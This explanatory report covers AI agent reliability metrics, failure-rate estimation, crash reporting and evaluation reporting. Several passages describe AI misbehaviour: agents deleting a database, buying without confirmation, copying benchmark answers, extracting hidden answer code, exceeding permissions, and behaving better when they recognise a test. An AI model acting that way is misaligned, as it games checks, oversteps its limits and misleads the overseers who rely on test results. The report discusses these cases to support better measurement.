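Both versions of the study conclude that overall reliability rose only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely detectable on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The study suggests that the structure of τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier. An airline agent has a fixed set of tools and rules, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

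Outcome consistency is still weak after the correction. The 15 agents on Princeton University's dashboard score between 0.55 and 0.87, averaged over the two benchmarks. A task with mixed results loses between 0.64 and 0.96 of its one possible point, so even the best agent gave mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.71, did so on 30% to 45%. In METR's repeated runs, the older GPT-5 also gave mixed results on about a third of tasks in one length range.

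Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On all 15 rows of the dashboard, the score for action mix is higher than the score for action order, typically by about a tenth. There is often more than one sensible order to do a job in, so the lower scores for order matter less than they may seem to.

Calibration improved clearly, most of all in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve as much. Discrimination scores on the dashboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The most accurate agent, which gets 80.0% of tasks right, scores only 0.54. Such an agent may predict roughly how often it will fail but not on which tasks, which leaves the shop in the same position as with Agent E.

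Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, though from a very low level, and has mostly stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether users could raise accuracy by discarding the results on which an agent was least confident. On τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding results at random for most models, and modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. All the agents were badly overconfident on τ-bench. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

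Most agents handled faults and changed formats well but had more trouble when the request was reworded. Prompt robustness on the dashboard ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and the drops were largest on GAIA. Misreading a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error then grows with each step. The researchers find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures better than a casual rewording. The test settings may explain part of this, because the rewording tests changed every request, while only about one call in fifty returned a fault in the fault tests.

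Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and the simulated airline is the closest of these tests to the online shop, so the low overall rate is little reassurance to a shop owner.

### How much the overall score adds to accuracy

The Princeton team gives each agent a single score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights. But the right weights depend on the use, according to a review of the February version on PREreview, a platform for open reviews of preprints. A bank would care more about rule-breaking than about uneven running costs, while the reverse might be true for a research assistant. The team agrees that users should choose their own weights, and adds that consistency can even be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the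 same ideas every time.

The reviewer also asks whether the metrics overlap and suggests checking how they correlate. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. These figures are imprecise because there are so few agents and several come from the same family of models, but the correlation with predictability is too high to be an accident.

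Much of this comes from how the Brier score is calculated. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. One that always states its true average success rate, as E does, scores 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%, even though it is no better at recognising its own mistakes. Predictability also varies far more between agents than the other two dimensions, so it has the most influence on the overall score even though all three are weighted equally. It accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the top agent on the dashboard (0.87) and the bottom one (0.69).

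This weakens the team's claim that its dimensions are independent of raw capability. The team anticipates the objection that capable models will turn out to be reliable, and replies that this is guaranteed only at perfect accuracy. The reply is logically correct, as Agents A and B show. In practice, however, overall reliability on the dashboard has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy, so ranking the 15 agents by accuracy alone would give most of the reliability ranking.

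The rates at which accuracy and reliability improve are also not comparable. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company blog post, puts the February trends on GAIA at about 0.21 a year for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, and calls this a sevenfold gap. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but a third of the reliability score is robustness, which averages about 0.93 on the dashboard and has almost no room to rise. If an agent's accuracy doubled while its reliability score rose by a tenth, those two figures would not show whether users would notice fewer unexpected failures.

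For the same reason, the Princeton study conflicts less than it seems to with the view of METR's researchers that greater reliability explains most of the growth in time horizons. What they meant by reliability appears in the study as higher accuracy. Its findings on mixed results and discrimination are more informative than its overall score, because they describe problems that higher accuracy does not automatically fix.

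The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score. All 15 agents on the dashboard score higher for safety than for overall reliability, so including it would have raised every agent's overall score. GPT-5.5, for example, scores 0.98 for safety even though it broke a rule in about 4% of tasks. The researchers argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% should not get a high safety score. But their formula would give that agent 0.99 because the safety score is itself an average, so leaving it out of the overall score does not solve the problem. A shop should look at the number of violations at each level of severity, which the study also reports.

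### Small samples and an AI judge

With 26 airline tasks, each task counts for almost four percentage points. If all five of an agent's runs agree on 17 tasks, the agent scores 65%, with a standard error of about nine points. An agent whose runs agree on 20 tasks may therefore be no more consistent. Extra runs of the same tasks would not help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few tasks. GAIA has six times as many, so conclusions about it are safer.

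The Princeton researchers found other problems with GAIA when they audited their own harness. Agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored alongside the task, and in many cases they had gone straight to websites that host a copy of the benchmark. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. These faults can distort accuracy and inflate consistency, because an agent that looks up the answer is right every time and one that cannot open the file is wrong every time. The team fixed them for the final version.

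The results can also depend heavily on the harness, and the study used only one for each benchmark. According to *HAL*, the same Princeton University group's leaderboard for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, with a harness built on Anthropic's Claude Code than with the group's own. Companies that sell agents usually tune the harness to the job, so a shop's agent could be more or less reliable than the same model in the study.

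The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers say they still need to check against human judges. The conversion from its ratings to the final weights is also lenient. On the scale given to GPT-4o, 6 to 8 out of 10 means high severity and covers exposed personal data and security problems, but the study counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Only critical failures, such as destroying data, get the full weight of 1. That is just four times the weight of a minor slip, although the loss from an emptied account could be thousands of times greater than that from a small overpayment.

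Asking a model how confident it is gives only a crude measure of its confidence. The review on PREreview notes that the answer can change with the wording of the question. Better methods include examining the probabilities a model assigns to its words and training a second model to predict failures. The Princeton team replies that ordinary customers cannot use most of these, because companies do not give them access to their models' internals. That is a fair defence if the aim is to measure what a customer can learn by asking. But because the tests rely on stated confidence, poor discrimination in them does not show that the model lacks usable information about its mistakes.

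### Would the metrics have caught real failures?

The study opens with three failures in real use and later claims that its metrics could have identified each weakness before release. One is Replit's deletion of a live database. In another, which a Washington Post journalist described in February 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs without getting the user's confirmation. In the third, which journalists reported in March 2024, a chatbot run by the New York City government gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law.

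Rabanser and colleagues matched these failures to metrics after the fact. They did not test the three systems, so nobody knows how the systems would have scored. The claim is more convincing for some cases than for others.

Operator is the case where a pre-release test would most plausibly have caught the failure. The rule was simple (ask before buying), and a test can check compliance automatically by giving the agent many shopping tasks and counting the purchases it makes without asking. Whether the test would have caught the failure depends on how often Operator bought without asking. If it did so once in 1,000 purchases, a test with 130 runs, the same number as in the study (26 airline tasks with five runs each), would have had an 88% chance of missing it.

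For the New York chatbot, the study proposes measuring calibration and outcome consistency. Calibration would have shown that the chatbot was too confident in its legal advice. But to measure it, testers need legal questions with known correct answers, which they could use to check the advice directly. Outcome consistency would reveal a problem only if the chatbot's answers to the same question varied, so a chatbot that gave every business the same illegal advice would score a perfect 1. An ordinary accuracy test, with questions chosen by someone who knows the city's rules, would probably have been enough to find the errors.

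For Replit, the study suggests analyzing error severity and testing whether the ban on deleting data still holds when reworded. Either might have worked, but only in a test environment with a database to delete and an instruction not to touch it. Neither GAIA nor the airline tasks include that situation, so the choice of scenarios would have mattered more than the choice of metric.

An appendix to the paper extends the argument to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became hostile or declared feelings for users during long conversations in 2023, and claims that consistency metrics would have captured this. The claim is made in hindsight, when a broad enough set of categories will fit almost any failure. The consistency metrics compare separate runs of the same task, and none of the paper's twelve metrics tracks how behaviour changes within one conversation.

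To test properly whether the metrics predict incidents, researchers would need to score a group of agents before release, then check later whether those with worse scores had caused more incidents for the amount of work they did. They would also need to count the agents that scored badly but went on to work well. The Princeton study does not attempt this, so its metrics are best treated as a sensible list of things to test, not as a proven way to predict incidents.

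The paper is more cautious in another appendix, which compares its approach with traditional reliability engineering. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure and a realistic picture of the demands the system will face. According to the paper, neither exists yet for an agent that may encounter any website or any customer's request. The paper describes its metrics as a first step towards such a measure. A shop that knows its agent has an outcome consistency of 0.87 and a safety score of 0.97 still cannot work out how many of next month's refunds will go wrong.

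## Measuring failure rates in deployed systems

A shop can estimate how many of next month's refunds will go wrong in common ways by testing its agent more before switching it on. For rare failures, the number of test runs needed soon becomes impractical.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose testers run the refund agent n times and see no severe failure. If the agent fails severely with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean test a 5% chance is the one at which

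(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, testers who see no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.3%, which is still compatible with 3,000 severe failures in a million refunds. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 refunds, testers need about 300,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 470,000 runs in total.

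The limit is a worst case, and the actual failure rate could be lower. An agent that never fails severely will always pass 1,000 runs, but one that fails severely in an average of one run per 1,000 also has about a 37% chance of passing. At METR's pace of about 1,000 runs every one to two weeks, 300,000 runs would take at least about six years. A simpler test with an automatic grader would be faster, but somebody would still have to write enough different refund requests for the extra runs to be informative.

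### When the rule of three misleads

Testers might reach 1,000 runs by writing 100 requests and running each one ten times. If the agent's failures depend entirely on the request, as Agent A's do, all ten runs of a request have the same result. The test then contains only 100 independent observations, so the limit is 3%, not 0.3%.

Most agents are less extreme. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that a test is worth:

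effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 runs are worth about 180, and the limit is about 1.65%.

Failures in use can also come in clusters. In deployment, unlike in an ordinary test, a customer who finds wording that makes the agent overpay may post it online, and hundreds of others may copy it the same afternoon.

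The limit also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose the agent fails severely only on foreign-currency refunds, and on one in 200 of those. If 1% of the test requests involve a foreign currency, the agent will fail severely once in 20,000 runs on average, and a test of 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of showing no severe failures. If 20% of the shop's real refunds involve a foreign currency, the agent will fail severely on one refund in 1,000 on average. More test runs with the same mix would make the estimate of the test rate more precise but would not correct this difference.

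### What a field rate needs

Once the agent is at work, every refund adds to the evidence, and the mix of requests is the real one. But a failure rate from the field needs six pieces of information:

- a definition of failure, such as any refund that differs from the amount due by more than €1;
- a way to detect it, such as comparing every payment with the order;
- a count of the failures;
- an exposure figure, meaning the amount of use in which they occurred, here the number of refunds the agent handled;
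- a severity scale, so that a €2 error and a €4,000 error do not count the same;
- the version of the system, because an update to the model or harness can change the rate overnight.

Counting failures requires deciding whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If a faulty update makes the agent overpay 500 customers, the shop has one fault to fix, but a failure rate per refund has to count all 500 wrong payments.

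An error count can rise while the error rate falls, so it can mislead without a measure of exposure. Suppose the agent made 20 severe errors last year and 40 this year. If refunds grew from 100,000 to 400,000, the rate halved, from 20 to 10 per 100,000. If refunds grew only to 125,000, the rate rose to 32 per 100,000. Small counts also vary by chance. A count of 20 has a standard error of about 4.5, so a rise to 25 with no change in use may be due to chance alone.

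### Failures that nobody notices

Because of detection bias, a system that people watch closely will seem to fail more often than one they ignore. Customers who get €4 instead of €40 will complain, but those who get €4,000 may keep quiet, so a shop that relies on complaints may miss its most expensive errors. If the shop starts comparing every payment with the order, the number of errors it records will jump even though the agent has not changed.

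*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal incident records to examine how the company notices failures in its cloud services, including the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. An "incident" here is a problem that engineers had to deal with, whether or not it harmed anyone. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with the same number from other cloud services. They then classified a smaller set of severe incidents by hand.

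People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automatic monitors reported the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7%. One reason is that a model can return a bad answer without any error message. Such invalid outputs, including failures of the filters that block harmful content, made up 14.5% of the severe incidents. Another reason is that nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

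More sensitive monitors would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors reported, compared with 3.8% in other services. One monitor in the study raises an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. That threshold can detect an outage, but a refund agent that makes a severe error once in 100,000 refunds would never trigger it.

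The 38.3% is a share of only the incidents that people or monitors noticed, so the monitors may have missed a larger share of all failures. The data also come from a single company and end before companies deployed agents on a large scale. Sidhu and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as evidence of systematic gaps in automatic detection. They add that AI has no widely used system for tracking near misses, which established high-risk industries track routinely.

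The shop can estimate how many errors go unreported by checking a random sample of refunds by hand. By the rule of three, if 3,000 randomly chosen refunds contain no severe error, the rate of severe errors could still be as high as one in 1,000. Sampling works well for common errors, but for rare ones the shop needs an automatic check on every payment.

### What US crash reporting requires

Automated driving has some of the best public data on AI failures, partly because crashes are easier to recognise than bad answers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This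 includes crashes in which the system handed control to a person just before impact.

A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone was killed or taken to hospital, that a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit, that an airbag went off or that a vehicle was towed away. It must report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The duty covers allegations the company has not verified, and fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

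For systems that only assist a driver, the reporting rules are looser. Detection bias is also a bigger problem, and it can make a manufacturer with better monitoring look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to get in touch.

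The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, and NHTSA does not adjust its counts for either. Published reports can also omit the system version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, because a company may ask the agency to keep these confidential.

### Waymo's crashes per million miles

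Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
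| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes. With a count that small, random variation means the true rate could be as high as about 0.03 per million miles, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark.

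A crash rate depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human figure has to count vehicles too. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the figure of 1.9 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

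Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with different methods. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or the incident was not really a crash.

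They then read the written account of each of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They concluded that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

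The result depends on this filtering. The 736 crashes include 372 involving driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. If the researchers had compared that rate with the police-reported human rate, Waymo would have looked about 80% worse than human drivers instead of 68% better. The filtering is justified, because people rarely report a scratched bumper to the police, while at the time Waymo had to report any contact. But it relies on the judgement of three people who read accounts the companies wrote.

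The other 95 police-reportable crashes include 50 from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 from Zoox. These companies do not publish comparable mileage, so their crash rates cannot be compared with Waymo's. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the federal system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with separate figures for driverless and supervised driving.

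### Disputes over the human comparison

Waymo's injury benchmark is adjusted upward because, by one federal estimate, people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, though the true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities. However, it makes Waymo's claim in a September 24, 2026 post that "at least 841 people" avoided injury too strong. The claim assumes that each prevented crash would have injured at least one person, but the number of prevented crashes is itself an estimate and would be about 510 without the adjustment.

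Some critics object to using human drivers as the benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human driver far too low a bar. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change the current level of danger, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest vehicles, a stricter benchmark. Better safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap, but the comparison does not separate out careful drivers.

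The roads also differ. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The results may not apply to snow, new cities or other companies' cars.

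Injury figures are harder to compare when some driverless cars are empty, because fewer people can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars had nobody on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimated the effect across several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes it examined and in 66% of the human-driven comparison crashes. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures describe how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Having fewer people at risk can also be a benefit, though Teoh and colleagues note that extra robotaxi traffic could cancel it.

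Jang found other ways the federal data can mislead. Tow-aways are an unreliable sign of severity because companies also tow a car that cannot restart its automated system, however slight the damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, while the other party's vehicle needed one in 159. Companies also record driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searched only for "None" in the 2021–2024 data would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies. In 20 of 112 crashes with a deployed airbag, the written account did not mention the airbag, and the AI model that Jang used to sort the crashes classified them as too minor to report to the police.

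None of these objections comes close to fully explaining the difference in crash rates, and studies using different methods find a difference in the same direction. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million miles. At the human rate of about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, Waymo would have had about one, with a one-in-three chance of having none. The rule of three puts the upper limit on Waymo's rate at 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human rate.

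### Failure rates for AI services

AI services have no standard unit for calculating failure rates, as vehicles have the mile. A developer could divide failures by requests, conversations, completed tasks or users, and the results would differ widely, since an agent may make dozens of requests to process one refund. Uptime, the share of time a service is available, is easier to define, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so a service with 99.9% uptime can still regularly give wrong ones.

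Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft shows that a detailed account of failures can reveal little about their rate. Generative AI incidents rose nearly tenfold from the GPT-3.5 period to the period after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The researchers attribute the rise to the millions of new users. That is plausible, but the paper gives no usage figures, and it omits the actual incident counts because of company policy. Without usage figures, readers can't tell whether incidents per request rose or fell, since they would have about halved if use grew twentyfold and about doubled if it grew fivefold.

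The study's percentages are shares of incidents, so they are not failure rates either. It found that 14.5% of severe incidents involved invalid outputs, which could be true of a service that gives one bad answer in a thousand or one in a million. Counts of press reports and companies' accounts of single failures also can't provide a failure rate unless someone reports how much the system was used.

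Different organisations may hold the figures needed to calculate an agent's failure rate. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident can be scattered among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on a model, so none of them sees everything. The developer of the refund agent's model may know how many requests the model handled but not which refunds were wrong. The shop can find the wrong refunds in its own accounts and calculate a failure rate for its own agent, but calculating a rate for the model across all shops would require the developer and its customers to combine their records and agree on what counts as a failure.

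## What a full report of evaluation results contains

Few shops have failure records of their own when they choose an agent. They depend on test results that somebody else has published, usually the developer. Suppose a developer announces that its refund agent scored 90% in a safety test. To interpret that number, a reader would need to know twelve things:

- Claim: what is the result supposed to show, and what score would have shown the opposite?
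- Tasks: what did the test ask, how many tasks did it have, and were they sound?
- Version: exactly which model did the testers run?
- Harness: what tools, memory and limits did the model have?
- Effort: how hard did the testers try to draw out its best performance?
- Safeguards: were its filters and refusals on or off?
- Runs: how many times did it attempt each task?
- Error margin: how far could chance have moved the score?
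- Cheating: how did the testers look for it, and how did they score it?
- Human comparison: how well do skilled people do on the same test?
- Evaluator: who ran the test, with what access, and who could block the report?
- Missing results: which tests went badly, or never appeared?

Leaving out any of these can change the conclusion, and recent tests of leading models provide real examples.

### One model, two harnesses

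ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. In this harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward as the game goes on. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

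| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out.

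The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do for a customer who switches those features on. The adapter score is also the better measure of danger, since an attacker would choose whichever harness worked best.

It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in its own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Sol would also have scored higher on a different harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that scores tripled when Sol could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations.

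One odd result in the table shows why readers need the number of runs. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This could be a real quirk of the model or chance, but ARC Prize doesn't give the number of runs or an error margin, so readers can't tell which.

### Broken tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a problem's description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI selected the problems from an older benchmark in 2024 to exclude faulty ones, but concluded in February 2026 that many faults remained.

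OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

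The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because o3 found them hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. That slow rise may have reflected the test's ceiling rather than a levelling off in AI coding ability.

Other faults raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. Because broken tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, nobody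 can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall, which could be too low because the closer reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

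The best score had reached 80.3%, so models must have passed some of the 30% of tasks that were broken. This is partly because some tests were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

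Changing the format of a sound test can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. When the test's designers later ran it in the harder format they recommend, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

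### Three ways to count cheating

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
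|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Readers who saw only the first estimate would rank Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more, while those who saw only the last would think Sol was far ahead of every rival. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it without data for several of the long tasks, which were already few. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. This helps explain why one interval has an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

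Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without it. Counting it as success gives credit for work that an employer would reject, such as when a shop's agent hits its targets by editing the refund records. A security team would still want to know that the model can find such exploits, so it needs the number of cheating attempts as well as the score.

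METR does not give that number. It says only that Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had tested with its usual agent harness. It adds that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which is a reason to publish both.

### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its diesel cars to do this, with software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted.

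Suppose the refund agent breaks the shop's rules on 10% of ordinary requests, but on only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test requests, testers will measure a violation rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, while the rate for the shop's customers will be 10%.

Testers who can read the model's written reasoning can count how often it mentions being tested, and compare the model's behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the others. The comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. It is also much less informative if the developer has trained the model to keep its reasoning looking harmless. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning.

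METR's observation does not show that Sol behaved better because it noticed the tests. Sol misbehaved quite openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggests OpenAI would also have caught worse behavior. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection. On that view, a clean result means little unless the testers also report what they did to rule out concealment.

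After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol "without production safeguards" did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but the two percentages don't establish whether Astra also ran without safeguards, how many cases there were, or whether Astra recognised the situation as a test. If there were 100 independent cases, a true rate of 3% would still be consistent with the 0% result, by the rule of three.

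### Safeguards, effort and human scores

Safeguards can make a model look less able than it is. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about dangerous biology, refuses 60 of them and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 30%. If someone gets around the refusals, and the model is equally good at the questions it refused, the score rises to 75%. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found developers reporting only the results of models with safeguards already in place. Such results describe the product as it was tested, but they are a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who defeats the safeguards.

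Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A low score after weak elicitation may mean only that the testers gave up early. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs a fuller account of elicitation than a claim that it has one.

Human scores can change how readers interpret a model's results. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on six chemistry and biology tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed steady improvement. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the humans, who had taken the test in its harder format. Even so, a safety team would make quite different decisions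 if it knew that the model was about as good as an expert, rather than only that it was better than the last model.

Unpublished results are the hardest omission for a reader to detect. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about three points, the highest score will average nearly five points above the versions' true level. Publishing that score without the other nine would mislead readers, even if it was reported accurately.

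### From model cards to STREAM

The system cards that developers now publish grew out of model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short records of what a model is for and how well it performs. System cards cover much more but have no common format, and McCaslin and colleagues found little consistency in how much detail the cards give about each evaluation.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard to fix this for one type of test, question-and-answer benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons risks. They drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

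| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which danger the test addresses; what score would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
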